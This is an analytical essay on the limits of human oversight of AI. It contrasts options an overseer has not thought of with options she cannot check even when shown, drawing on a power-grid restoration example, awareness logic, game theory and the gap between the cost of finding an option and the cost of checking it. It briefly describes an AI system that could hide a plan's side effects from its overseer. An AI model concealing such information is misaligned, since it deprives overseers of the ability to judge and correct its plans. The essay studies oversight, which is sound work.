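# Options an Overseer Has Not Thought Of and Options an Overseer Cannot Grasp When Shown

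## Two ways an overseer can miss a good option

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer must accept or reject what an AI system proposes, and can stop what it does. The system is often used because it is more capable than she is at the task. It may then propose an option (an action, a plan or a proof) that she would not have reached by herself.

An overseer can miss a good option in two ways. She may never have thought of it, in which case she only needs to hear of it. Or she may have a complete description and still be unable to tell whether the option would work, because the description is too long to check or relies on facts or concepts she lacks. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, separates options people would not have thought of from options they would not recognise as successful even when shown.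 For example, people in the eleventh century could not have told from a sketch that an air conditioner would work. According to the article, a system can surprise people without being cleverer than they are overall, perhaps by searching a part of the possibilities that they handle badly.

### The test by telling

We can separate the two cases by telling the overseer the option in full and seeing whether she can then judge it. She can judge it if her verdict depends on its merits, so that she would accept a sound option and reject a flawed one that looked much the same. If she can, all she lacked was the idea. If she still can't, telling her again won't help, because she has already been told everything about it.

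Disclosure does not include lessons in physics or a worked argument that the plan will succeed. A system may add, perhaps correctly, that the plan works, but an overseer who accepts the plan for that reason is trusting the system's report rather than judging the plan herself.

A system also cannot disclose information it does not contain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an overseer who asks a system for the main side effects of its plan. The system either answers honestly or hides them, and a decision to hide them would appear in its internal reasoning. The paper also includes the case of a system that designs a new chemical compound with destructive properties that nobody expected. The cause of that harm lies outside the system, so even an honest answer would have left it out.

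### The power-grid example

Suppose an engineer must restore a damaged power grid. The best plan she knows is worth 10 on an arbitrary scale. A more capable system proposes another plan, worth 15 if it is sound and minus 50 if it is flawed, for example because it would bring down the part of the grid that still works. She can accept the proposal or use her own plan.

With these payoffs, accepting a flawed plan is a much worse mistake than rejecting a sound one. It leaves her 60 worse off than her own plan would have, while rejecting a sound plan loses her only 5. Unless she can examine the plan itself, she should therefore accept it only if she is more than 12/13 (about 92%) sure that it is sound. At 90%, the proposal is worth 8.5 on average, less than the 10 she already has.

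In version one, the plan is to borrow power from a neighbouring grid. The engineer, who may be tired or new to the region, had not thought of it, but she recognises it at once. She knows what to ask (is the connecting line intact, how much can the neighbour spare) and how to get the answers. Spain's operators used this option after the blackout of 28 April 2025, which affected about 60 million people. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) describes how they restarted gas and hydroelectric plants while France sent up to 2 gigawatts across the border and Morocco another 900 megawatts.

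In version two, the plan is a switching schedule of 40,000 steps. She understands each step, such as opening a breaker or moving a line to the other busbar, but cannot work out what the steps do together. (A busbar is the conductor inside a substation to which lines, generators and consumers connect.) Nobody can send electricity down a chosen line. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that when a line goes out of service, its flow spreads over the remaining lines and may overload them. The effect of step 900 therefore depends on the 899 steps before it. The number of possible actions also grows quickly. A substation that controls N elements allows up to 2^N switching actions, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so one with ten elements allows up to 1,024.

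The inquiry into the Iberian blackout suggests how hard such joint effects are to trace. According to the *28 April 2025 Blackout* page of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, an expert panel that grew to 49 members was set up on 12 May 2025. The panel published the detailed sequence of events on 3 October and its account of the root causes on 20 March 2026. It attributed the blackout to a combination of many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected one after another. The panel spent some of those months drafting recommendations, but it also had the advantage of knowing the outcome, whereas the engineer has to predict one.

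In version three, the plan relies on a physical effect she has never heard of. The description may fit on one page, and she could carry out every instruction, but nothing she knows gives her a reason to expect that doing so would restore power. She has a background gap, meaning she lacks facts or concepts that somebody could teach her.

### Uncertainty, unawareness and reasoning left undone

Until someone mentions the neighbouring grid, the engineer is unaware that she could borrow power from it, meaning that she does not have the possibility in mind at all. She would be uncertain if she had it in mind but did not know whether it held. She might wonder, for instance, whether the neighbour has power to spare tonight, and she could then estimate the chances or telephone and ask. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) draws this contrast, and the economist Burkhard Schipper describes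 unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information (Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, surveys the field). An unaware engineer assigns borrowed power no probability, not even a low one, and does not think to telephone.

In everyday speech, being aware of something can mean knowing it. In Schipper's example, someone who was "aware of the red traffic light" knew that it was red. The economists Modica and Rustichini (1999) argued in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* that uncertainty alone is a poor model of ignorance, because much of ignorance is being unable to describe completely how things might stand.

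A person can know that she has probably overlooked something, which the literature calls awareness of unawareness, but Schipper points out that she cannot know she has overlooked a particular thing, because she would have to think of it to name it. So the engineer can ask whether she has missed anything, but not about the neighbouring grid. This is a good reason to want a system that volunteers options.

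The switching schedule poses a different problem. The engineer has been shown the schedule, so she is aware of it. She also knows the state of the grid, the laws of power flow and all 40,000 steps, which together determine whether the plan works. She is uncertain about the result only because she cannot carry the reasoning through, so further measurements would not settle it.

Logicians have often set this difficulty aside by assuming logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The standard complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry, is that real agents have limited powers of reasoning. The logician Jaakko Hintikka conceded in 1962 that a person who knows one thing may fail to see that it entails another, particularly if both are complicated. A logically omniscient engineer would know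 whether the schedule was sound as soon as she had it, so version two cannot arise in a theory that assumes logical omniscience. She would still not know about the unknown physical effect, because it does not follow from anything she knows.

Researchers have used the word "unawareness" for more than one of these failings. Schipper reports that computer scientists who modelled it formally mostly wanted to describe agents who are not logically omniscient, while economists focused on lack of conception. A result about unawareness may therefore apply to the example of the forgotten neighbour but not to that of the schedule.

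### What a duty to tell can protect

Suppose a rule requires the system to tell a human before it acts. The rule works when the plan is to borrow power, because the engineer can see whether the plan is sound or the connecting line is damaged. She gains 5 in the first case and keeps her 10 in the second. When the plan is the long schedule or the unfamiliar effect, she hears all of it but still has only her earlier confidence in the system to go on. She can reject all such plans and lose 5 each time one is sound, or accept them and risk losing 60. Either way, the file will show that a human received the plan and made a decision.

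Actual rules usually require more than telling the overseer. The European Union's AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, "as appropriate and proportionate". High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, for which the obligations begin on 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. A stop button works whichever plan the engineer has in front of her, but knowing when to press it is harder. If the plan has 40,000 interacting steps, it is doubtful that she can interpret the output as the Act requires.

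Nine national cybersecurity agencies, led by the American CISA and the Australian ASD's ACSC, have issued similar advice for operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical processes. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, they tell operators to keep people involved in critical decisions and to explore tools that make an AI system's decisions easier to understand. They also say it is an open question whether such tools would be adequate in these settings.

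Political theories of delegation face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government presuppose a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. A legislature can delegate powers to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take the powers back. If the gap in capability is radical, Rost expects checks that used to work independently to weaken together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. The argument is conceptual and concerns a hypothetical superintelligent authority, but checks can also weaken together without one. The engineer's powers to question, reject and stop a plan all depend on her ability to judge it, which she loses when the schedule is long enough.

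She might not need to judge the plan if she could judge the system's record. Rost discusses a similar view from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that people may rightly follow an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, provided they can assess how well it has served them. If 95 of the system's last 100 schedules had worked, and the new one resembled them, accepting it would be worth 11.75 on average, so she would do well to accept. Such a record would give her a reason to trust the system, but it would not help her pick out the five bad schedules, and she could rely on it only if she could tell afterwards which schedules had worked.

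### How the case depends on the overseer, her time and her tools

One option can fall under several cases at once. Borrowing power from another grid may require a long procedure for joining the two, so the engineer sees the point of the plan immediately but can't check the details. A 40,000-step schedule may rely on a physical effect she doesn't know. A colleague could teach her the physics, but the schedule's length would still be a problem.

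The same option can also fall under different cases for different people. In an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a chief executive without technical training supervises an AI coding agent, which proposes restructuring a program's login code. The agent inspects the code, which the executive cannot do, and finds a hidden timing fault. The change would expose the fault and leave some customers unable to log in under heavy traffic. A senior programmer with the same code and proposal might well spot the problem.

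Time matters as much as training. Van der Sar and colleagues note that simulation takes so much computation that grid operators often rely on experience to solve problems in real time. An engineer with a month and a simulator she trusts could run the whole schedule and watch what happens, but with twenty minutes and no simulator she couldn't assess it. Van der Sar and colleagues also hope that machine learning will find cheap remedies that "may currently go unnoticed by human operators", which could mean remedies nobody has thought of or remedies nobody could confirm in time.

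Tools can change the form of what the overseer has to judge. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to switch a simulated grid of 14 substations, then used its decisions to build two simpler controllers. One was a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, with 199 nodes. The other was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many such trees, with 190,628 nodes. Both kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the original network. An engineer could therefore use the tree, which she can read through, and get the same performance as from a forest nearly a thousand times larger.

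The study did not test whether engineers who read the small tree could predict its effect on a grid, and there is reason to doubt that they could. In one simulated episode, the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% above its rated load. The tree's 199 nodes show only which switch to throw under which conditions, not what the lines will carry afterwards, and Dmitruka and Freivalds found the overload by running the simulation.

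## Why awareness logic treats telling as a cure

Awareness logic is the formal study of what people know when there are things they have not thought of. In most of its models, a person who hears of a possibility can immediately reason about it as well as someone who had it in mind all along. This is roughly right for the engineer who had forgotten the neighbouring grid, but badly wrong for the one with the 40,000-step schedule. The mismatch comes from assumptions theorists made while repairing the standard model of knowledge, which could not represent unawareness.

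### Why an ordinary state space leaves no room for unawareness

The standard model starts from a set S of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states, so "the neighbour has power to spare" is the set of states in which it does. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the engineer knows E, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. To describe unawareness, we add U(E), the set of states in which she is unaware of E.

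Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this addition fails. One of their examples is a man having a house built who does not foresee that city regulations could forbid his planned driveway. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and he does not know that he does not know, because he has never considered the question. In the usual version of the model, people always know what they do not know, so theorists had tried to represent unawareness by dropping that property.

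A story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson shows why this is not enough. If a man had broken in during the night, the dog would have barked, and if another dog had got in, the cat would have howled. Both animals were silent, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and rules nothing out. On the quiet night, he does not know that a man broke in and does not know that he does not know it, so he seems to be unaware of a human intruder. But the quiet night is the only state in which he is unaware of a human intruder, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody broke in" are the same event. Watson is aware of that event, so he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder in particular, which makes no sense.

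The general result rests on four conditions, here in the form that Schipper gives them:

- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- KU-introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU-reflection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
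- Necessitation: she knows whatever is true in every state. K(S) = S.

Take any event E. By AU-reflection, every state in U(E) is also in U(U(E)). Plausibility, applied to the event U(E), places all of these states in ¬K(¬K(U(E))). KU-introspection makes K(U(E)) empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of S, and the states in question lie in ¬K(S). By necessitation there are no such states. Therefore:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

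She is never unaware of anything. The sentence "she does not know that she is unaware of the neighbour" is true in every state, so by necessitation she knows it. But if she were unaware of the neighbour, plausibility and AU-reflection would imply that she does not know it.

Under necessitation, the engineer knows every tautology, including "either the neighbour has power to spare or it does not". Someone who has not thought of the neighbour does not know that. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, concludes that necessitation cannot count against the standard model, because any agent who is unaware of something violates this condition, and proposes a revised condition that allows for unawareness. However, Dekel and colleagues also proved a second impossibility result from a weaker condition, which requires only that someone aware of a proposition knows some tautology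 about it, such as that it implies itself.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object on different grounds. Some states in a model represent situations the modeller wants to describe, while others only specify what the agent considers possible. They see no reason to impose the conditions on the second kind. They construct a three-state model in which all four conditions hold at the state that matters and the agent is unaware of something there.

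Fritz and Lederman then prove an impossibility result of their own. Suppose anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. In an ordinary state space, p is the same event as "p and a tautology", so someone aware of p is also aware of the tautology, and hence of its negation, a contradiction. A contradiction is the same event as "a contradiction and q" for any q, so she is aware of everything. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it and being able to process it, and argue that two of these three kinds of awareness need not obey the rule about "and". The notion of awareness most economists use does obey both rules, so the argument still makes the ordinary model unusable for that notion.

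### Two ways to repair the model

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, wanted logics for people and machines with limited powers of reasoning. In the awareness structures of their fuller 1988 paper, they kept the ordinary states and attached to each one a set of formulas, the sentences of a formal language, of which the agent is aware there. The agent implicitly knows a formula φ if φ is true in every state she considers possible. She knows it explicitly if she also has φ in her awareness set. With L for implicit knowledge, A for awareness and K now for explicit knowledge:

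Kφ if and only if Lφ and Aφ

Let n stand for "the neighbour has power to spare". The formula "n or not n" is true in every state, so the engineer knows it implicitly, but she does not know it explicitly while n is missing from her awareness set. Necessitation therefore fails for explicit knowledge, and the last step of the impossibility proof no longer follows.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004; journal version 2006) replaced the single state space with a lattice, an ordered family of richer and poorer spaces. Schipper illustrates it with the owner of a firm and a possible buyer, who both know that each share is now worth $100. The owner has in mind a lawsuit that would lower the value of each share by $20, and the buyer an innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, and each knows that the other has not thought of theirs.

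The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. Two poorer spaces sit below it, one that can express only the lawsuit and one that can express only the innovation. The bottom space has a single state and can express neither. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer space, and the counterpart leaves out whatever the poorer space cannot express. The true state is in the richest space, but the owner considers possible only the two states in the lawsuit space. He therefore does not know whether the lawsuit will come, and the innovation appears in neither state. He places the buyer's view in the bottom space, because he knows the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit and he himself has not thought of the innovation. The buyer, who has thought only of the innovation, mistakenly places the owner's view there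 too.

Halpern and Rêgo point out in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* that a statement in these models can be true, false or undefined. "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" has no truth value in a space that cannot express the innovation. The statement is therefore no longer true in every state, so necessitation does not imply that he knows it.

Schipper prefers the lattice for studying how people reason about each other, because each person's part of it can be read as that person's own view of the situation. An awareness structure suits an outside observer, because if the buyer were shown the structure that describes her, she would learn of the lawsuit.

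### Awareness that depends only on vocabulary

The two repairs are closely related. Halpern and Rêgo show that the lattice models correspond to awareness structures in which agents know what they are aware of and their awareness is "generated by primitive propositions". A primitive proposition is a statement with no smaller statements inside it, such as "breaker 212 is open". The second condition means that a person is aware of a formula exactly when she is aware of every primitive proposition in it.

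Suppose the engineer is aware of p and of q. She is then aware of every formula built from them, such as "p and q", "if p then not q" and "the system knows p, or the engineer is aware of q". Negating a formula, joining two formulas or adding "she knows that" in front never introduces a new primitive proposition, so length never prevents her from being aware of a formula, even one with a million symbols.

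Suppose she explicitly knows some premises that together entail φ. The premises are true in every state she considers possible, so φ is too, and she knows φ implicitly. If she is aware of every primitive proposition in φ, she is also aware of φ. She then knows φ explicitly, because explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness.

What the engineer knows already determines whether the schedule works. Her premises and the conclusion contain only statements she understands, such as "breaker 212 is open after step 900" and "line 7 is overloaded after step 901". In the model, she therefore knows the answer as soon as she has read the steps, as if she were logically omniscient. A real engineer might fail to solve a far smaller problem. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, has more than a trillion rows for a formula with only 40 primitive propositions.

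In a model of awareness logic, someone who has all the relevant facts can fail to judge an option only because her vocabulary lacks the terms for it. Telling her about the option supplies those terms, so it cures the failure completely.

The restriction is strong. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) calls it "not completely innocent" and asks whether someone who can think about each primitive proposition can also think about all of them joined in a very complicated formula. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) accepts this consequence for awareness defined as having the basic mental resources to represent a proposition. Under that definition, a person can be aware of what is meant by a nearly endless sentence of the form "Iggy believes that Jiggy believes that Iggy believes...", even if thinking it through would take more neurons than fit in a human head. This is a reasonable definition,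 but an overseer could be aware of a plan in this sense and still be unable to assess it.

Fagin and Halpern's original awareness sets have no such restriction and can contain any formulas. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo (2006) say that being aware of a formula may mean being familiar with its primitive propositions or being able to compute within a given time whether it is true. Elliott finds four senses in Fagin and Halpern's discussion, including consciously attending to a possibility and being able to derive a conclusion from one's stored beliefs in the time available. Awareness can even depend on the order of words, since an unrestricted set may contain "p and q" but not "q and p". Schipper suggests that such sets could describe people who read only the top of a list of search results.

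Telling is not a cure if awareness is read as what an agent can compute in the time available. The engineer's awareness set can contain every statement about a single breaker and still lack the statement that the schedule works. Reading that statement aloud to her does not add it to the set, because she still cannot work out in twenty minutes whether it is true. The logic can therefore represent both of her difficulties, and the conclusion that telling is a cure comes from the restriction on vocabulary.

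The restriction suits economists, who set out to study lack of conception, whereas computer scientists set out to study limited reasoning in general. According to Schipper, it lets a modeller isolate the effect of unawareness, say on a share sale, without wondering whether bad arithmetic caused part of it. But it also leaves out of the model the difficulty that an overseer has with a long plan.

*Unawareness of Theorems* uses several state spaces to describe otherwise rational agents who go wrong because they are unaware of a theorem. In this model, a failure of reasoning is another gap in awareness. That fits an engineer who would see that a plan was sound if somebody reminded her of the right theorem, but not one who knows the laws of power flow and has to apply them to 40,000 steps.

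### The forgotten neighbour as a game

Game theorists draw a game as a tree, with decisions at the branching points and payoffs at the ends. Normally all the players have the same tree in mind. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, let each player have a different tree, containing only the moves that player is aware of.

In their example, player A can end the game at once, which gives both players 1, or pass the turn to player B. B can then move across, which gives A nothing and B 2, or down, which gives A 2 and B 3. If both are aware of every move, A should pass and B should move down. If A has not thought of B's move down, A expects nothing from passing and ends the game, which leaves both worse off. A may instead have thought of the move but be unsure whether B has. If the chance that B is unaware of it is p, A's expected payoff from passing is 2(1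 − p), so A should pass only if p is less than one half.

We need two trees for the forgotten neighbour. In the poorer tree, the engineer can use her own plan, worth 10, or leave the grid as it is, worth 0. The richer tree begins with a move by the system, which either mentions the neighbouring grid or stays silent. It also lets the engineer borrow power, which is worth 15 if the connecting line is intact and minus 50 if it is damaged.

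If the system stays silent, play is in the richer tree, but the engineer considers only possibilities in the poorer one and uses her own plan. If the system mentions the neighbour, her reasoning moves to the richer tree. She telephones to ask about the line, borrows power if it is intact and otherwise uses her own plan. If the line is intact with probability q, her expected payoff is 15q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 5q, which is 14 when q = 0.8. Apart from the cost of the call, hearing about the neighbour cannot leave her worse off, but this does not show that the system has any reason to tell her.

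*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) lists the rules for such a family of trees. We get a poorer tree by pruning branches from the full one, and its ends must be ends of the full tree, with payoffs already attached. Players do not forget moves they were once aware of. They also expect their future view of the game to stay within their present view, even when their view is about to change. So the engineer in the poorer tree has no plan for what to do if the system mentions the neighbour, because to make one she would already need to have thought of the neighbour.

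A small prompt can move someone to the richer tree. Franke and de Jager (2008), in *Now that you mention it*, describe a woman who has lost her keys. They might be in her pocket, on the nail behind the door, by the telephone, in the car or in the sugar jar, but only the first three places have occurred to her. She searches those three and finds nothing. Only the car and the sugar jar remain, but she has thought of neither, so as far as she can tell there is nowhere left to look. Then a boy asks whether she left the keys in the car. His question gives her no information about where they are, but it makes her think of the car, and she goes straight out to look. An advertisement about keys left in cars or a passing driver's horn could have had the same effect.

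### What has been assumed

Telling the engineer about the option solves the problem in these models because of three assumptions. The first is that the system can describe the option in words that give her the propositions she lacked. The second is that she reasons perfectly in a language that now includes those propositions. The third is that she knows the option's value as soon as she hears about it.

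The assumption about words is easy to grant for the neighbouring grid, since the engineer already has the concept of a grid and knows that hers has a neighbour. It is harder to grant for the plan that relies on an unknown physical effect. The system can name the effect and she can learn to use the name, which may be enough for a modeller to add a primitive proposition to her awareness set. But she also needs to know how the effect bears on the lines and generators she is responsible for.

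In an awareness structure, she may already have this knowledge implicitly before she becomes aware of it. Schipper finds such implicit knowledge hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Some authors describe it as what the agent would know if she became aware. Schipper replies that in becoming aware she may also receive new information, so what she then knows need not match what she implicitly knew before. Talk of implicit knowledge is natural in the case of the forgotten neighbour, because the engineer knew about the connecting line all along and a word from the system was enough to make her use what she knew. In the case of the unknown effect, there was no such knowledge to recall.

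The assumption of perfect reasoning fails for the schedule. The games also make this assumption because, as Foo and Schipper report, all the main approaches to them use the vocabulary-based kind of awareness. In these games, once the schedule appears as a branch in the engineer's tree, she can follow the branch to its end and read off the payoff.

The assumption about payoffs can fail even for short and familiar options. Franke and de Jager give the example of a farmer who wants to bake a cake but has no eggs. His friend, an expert baker, asks whether he has thought of making shortbread. If the farmer had got the idea from a photograph, he would still have had to look up whether shortbread needs eggs. But he can infer from his friend's question that it doesn't, because an expert would know, and a helpful expert would not have mentioned shortbread if it needed eggs. Hearing about shortbread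 makes him aware of the option, but he relies on trust in his friend to conclude that it will work. An overseer can draw the same inference when an AI system suggests a plan.

Halpern and Rêgo state the assumption explicitly. One of their conditions makes a player's payoff depend only on the moves in the underlying game, and they take the payoffs to be common knowledge, though they also show how to do without this. They are more cautious about chance events, arguing that a player who becomes aware that something might happen need not understand how likely it is. They contrast this with Yossi Feinberg's games, in which an unaware player's probabilities are the true ones, rescaled to cover only the events she has thought of, so she learns the correct probability of another event when she becomes aware of it.

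The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø offered a less demanding rule in 2013. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules some possibilities out, and those that remain keep their odds relative to one another. Karni and Vierø proposed that the same should hold in the other direction, when a person's set of possibilities grows, and they called this reverse Bayesianism. If E and F are old possibilities, P is her probability before and P′ her probability after, then:

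P′(E) / P′(F) = P(E) / P(F)

Suppose the engineer thought the local gas plant had a 60% chance of restarting tonight and a 40% chance of staying off. When she hears of the neighbour, each case divides into one where the connecting line is intact and one where it is damaged. The rule requires her to keep the odds of a restart at three to two, but it leaves open how likely she should think the line is to be intact in each case. If she thinks an intact line is 95% likely, borrowing power without checking is worth 11.75, which is better than her own plan. If she thinks it is 50% likely, borrowing is worth minus 17.5. Both sets of beliefs satisfy the rule, so it does not determine whether she should accept.

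Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for keeping beliefs consistent as awareness grows, so it is no objection that the rule doesn't set the probability of the new possibility. That probability has to come from another source, which in the neighbour's case is a telephone call.

### Knowing that something is missing

The people in the models discussed so far do not suspect that they have missed anything, but real people often do. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a physician who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The physician knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient, but cannot say what they are. Similarly, an investor in a fund knows that its managers are aware of market issues that the investor has never considered.

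To express this, Halpern and Rêgo add "there is some x" to the language of awareness logic. With e for the engineer and s for the system, we can then write two statements that are easy to confuse:

K_e ∃x (A_s x ∧ ¬A_e x)

∃x K_e (A_s x ∧ ¬A_e x)

The upper formula means that the engineer knows the system is aware of something that she is not aware of. The lower formula means that she knows this about a particular thing. The upper formula can be true when the lower one is false, just as someone can know that a lottery has a winner without knowing who won.

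The vocabulary rule also makes everyone automatically aware of the possibility that "there is something I am unaware of", because that sentence contains no primitive propositions. Halpern and Rêgo consider this unreasonable for many purposes and suggest a weaker rule. Their early logics also could not describe someone who is unsure whether she has thought of everything. According to Schipper, they corrected this in 2013 by combining features of awareness structures and the lattice.

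Halpern and Rêgo represent such a suspicion in a game by a "virtual move", an extra branch for something a player might do but that the person drawing the tree cannot describe. That person estimates what would follow, but she may be wrong about the payoffs, and the move may not exist. In one of their examples, a country at war suspects its enemy of having a new technology. The suspicion can encourage the country to seek peace even if it does not know what the technology is. Someone may also put off a decision because she thinks she might learn of further moves.

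The engineer can use a virtual move to decide whether to consult the system. Suppose asking takes time worth 1 to her, and she estimates a chance r of getting a plan worth 15 that she can check. Asking gains her 5r on average, so it is worthwhile if r is above 0.2. She can work this out without any idea of what the plan might be. But r covers only plans she can check, so her reason for asking is much weaker if the system is likely to return a better plan that she cannot judge.

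The physician and the investor avoid this difficulty by leaving the decision to an expert, so they do not need to hear or assess what the expert has thought of. An overseer who must accept or reject each proposal still has to decide for herself, and knowing that the system has thought of more than she has does not tell her which proposals to accept.

Halpern and Rêgo also use virtual moves for chess, where the players know every legal move and can see the whole board. The players don't have time to follow each line of play to its end, so they stop at some point and estimate how good the position is, much as chess programs do.

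## The cost of finding an option and the cost of checking it

A chess player who stops calculating after six moves has run out of time, not overlooked a rule or a piece. The engineer has the same problem with the switching schedule. Two quantities describe both situations. The finding cost of an option is the time or computation a person needs to come up with it, and the checking cost is the time or computation she needs to judge it once someone has stated it.

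An option takes too long for an overseer to check if she has its full description and all the relevant facts, but checking it would take more time than she has. Whether an option falls into this category depends on the option, her tools and her deadline. The plan based on an unknown physical effect does not, because she could not calculate whether it works from what she knows, however much time she had.

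Coming up with an idea takes time too. Perhaps the engineer missed the neighbouring grid only because she stopped searching before she found it. If so, unawareness would be another result of having too little time.

### Unawareness as search time

The computer scientists Devanur and Fortnow (2009), in *A Computational Theory of Awareness and Decision Making*, define a person's unawareness of an object as the time she would need to generate it. She starts from a context, such as "restaurants in Chicago". An enumeration process then lists objects one after another, consulting an environment that includes her memory, other people, books and the internet. Her unawareness of an object is the time until it appears on the list, and it is infinite if the object never appears.

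On this definition, unawareness comes in degrees and changes over time. A newly printed paper on top of a reading pile is easy to reach, but it gets harder to reach as other papers land on it. Someone listing American presidents will soon name Washington and Lincoln but may take much longer to name James Garfield, unless somebody has just mentioned him. The things a person can be unaware of are strings of symbols, such as a restaurant's name, so they need not be true or false, as the formulas of awareness logic are.

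People search in different ways, so Devanur and Fortnow also give a version that does not depend on who is searching. It uses a universal search procedure that Leonid Levin published in 1973. For an object x in a context y:

U(x | y) = the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of t × 2^|p|

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits, and t is the number of steps it takes to output x when given y and access to the environment. The factor 2^|p| arises because the right program isn't known in advance, so the procedure runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length |p| 1/2^|p| of the running time. A ten-bit program gets one step in every 1,024, so if it needs 50 steps to output x, then x appears after about 51,200 steps of the whole search. An object is easy to find if a short, fast program outputs it.

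The formula holds only up to a constant factor, so small numbers can illustrate it but do not measure anything. Suppose three programs would lead the engineer to the neighbouring grid before anyone mentions it, and a fourth becomes available afterwards:

| What the program does | Length in bits | Steps | Steps × 2^length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through every item on every map in the control room | 6 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
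| Goes through everything that has supplied power before | 10 | 50 | 51,200 |
| Looks for lines that cross the region's border | 14 | 2 | 32,768 |
| Copies the last thing the system said | 3 | 4 | 32 |

Her unawareness is 32,768 at first, the smallest of the top three products. Once the system mentions the neighbour, the option is part of the context, so a very short program can copy it and her unawareness falls to 32.

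The same thing happens with the switching schedule. Suppose a 20-bit program takes a billion steps to find it, for a product of about 10^15. Once the system has disclosed the schedule, the three-bit copying program takes 40,000 steps, one for each entry, and the product falls to 320,000. Disclosure has made the schedule about three billion times easier to generate, and the remaining work is roughly that of reading it out.

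Now suppose that checking the schedule means recalculating the flows on the grid after each of its 40,000 entries. At a million operations each time, that makes 40 billion operations. A computer might do them in under a minute, but a person working by hand would never finish. Showing the overseer the schedule does not reduce this work, because the calculation can only start once there is a schedule to check.

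Devanur and Fortnow do not include a cost for this calculation. In their model, a function f gives the value of each object, and the simplest decision maker takes the first object on her list that f marks as acceptable. An appendix adds a cost g(t) for searching for t steps. She then stops when the value of the best object so far, minus g(t), is at least the net value she expects from searching further. But t counts only the time spent generating objects, so learning an object's value adds nothing to the cost. The games with unaware players rest on much the same assumption. It is reasonable for choices involving restaurants and advertisements, the kind Devanur and Fortnow mostly discuss.

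In one of their examples, a judge orders a defendant to hand over a document, and the defendant delivers it at a random place in a huge stack of paper. The plaintiffs have the document but are still unaware of it, because it would take them a very long time to find. Devanur and Fortnow suggest that the judge could require the defendant to supply a simple procedure that quickly produces the document. This would help plaintiffs who can't find a document, but it would do much less for plaintiffs who have already found the right ledger and need a year to work out whether its figures conceal a fraud.

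### Factoring, the Jacobian conjecture and chess

Factoring a number can be far harder than checking its factors. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Recovering them is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second.

The RSA challenge numbers are published products of two large primes. In 2020, researchers factored one of them, RSA-250, which has 250 digits. Its two factors have 125 digits each, so a person could check the result by hand with about 16,000 single-digit multiplications, without trusting the researchers or reading their code.

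The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. If someone proposes a counterexample and names two different points that the map sends to the same place, checking it only requires computing the determinant and applying the map to both points. Finding such a map is much harder, because there are infinitely many polynomial maps and nearly all fail one of these two tests.

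In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the evidence and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" belongs to NP, because the factor itself is the evidence. A question can belong to NP even if nobody can find the evidence quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are like this.

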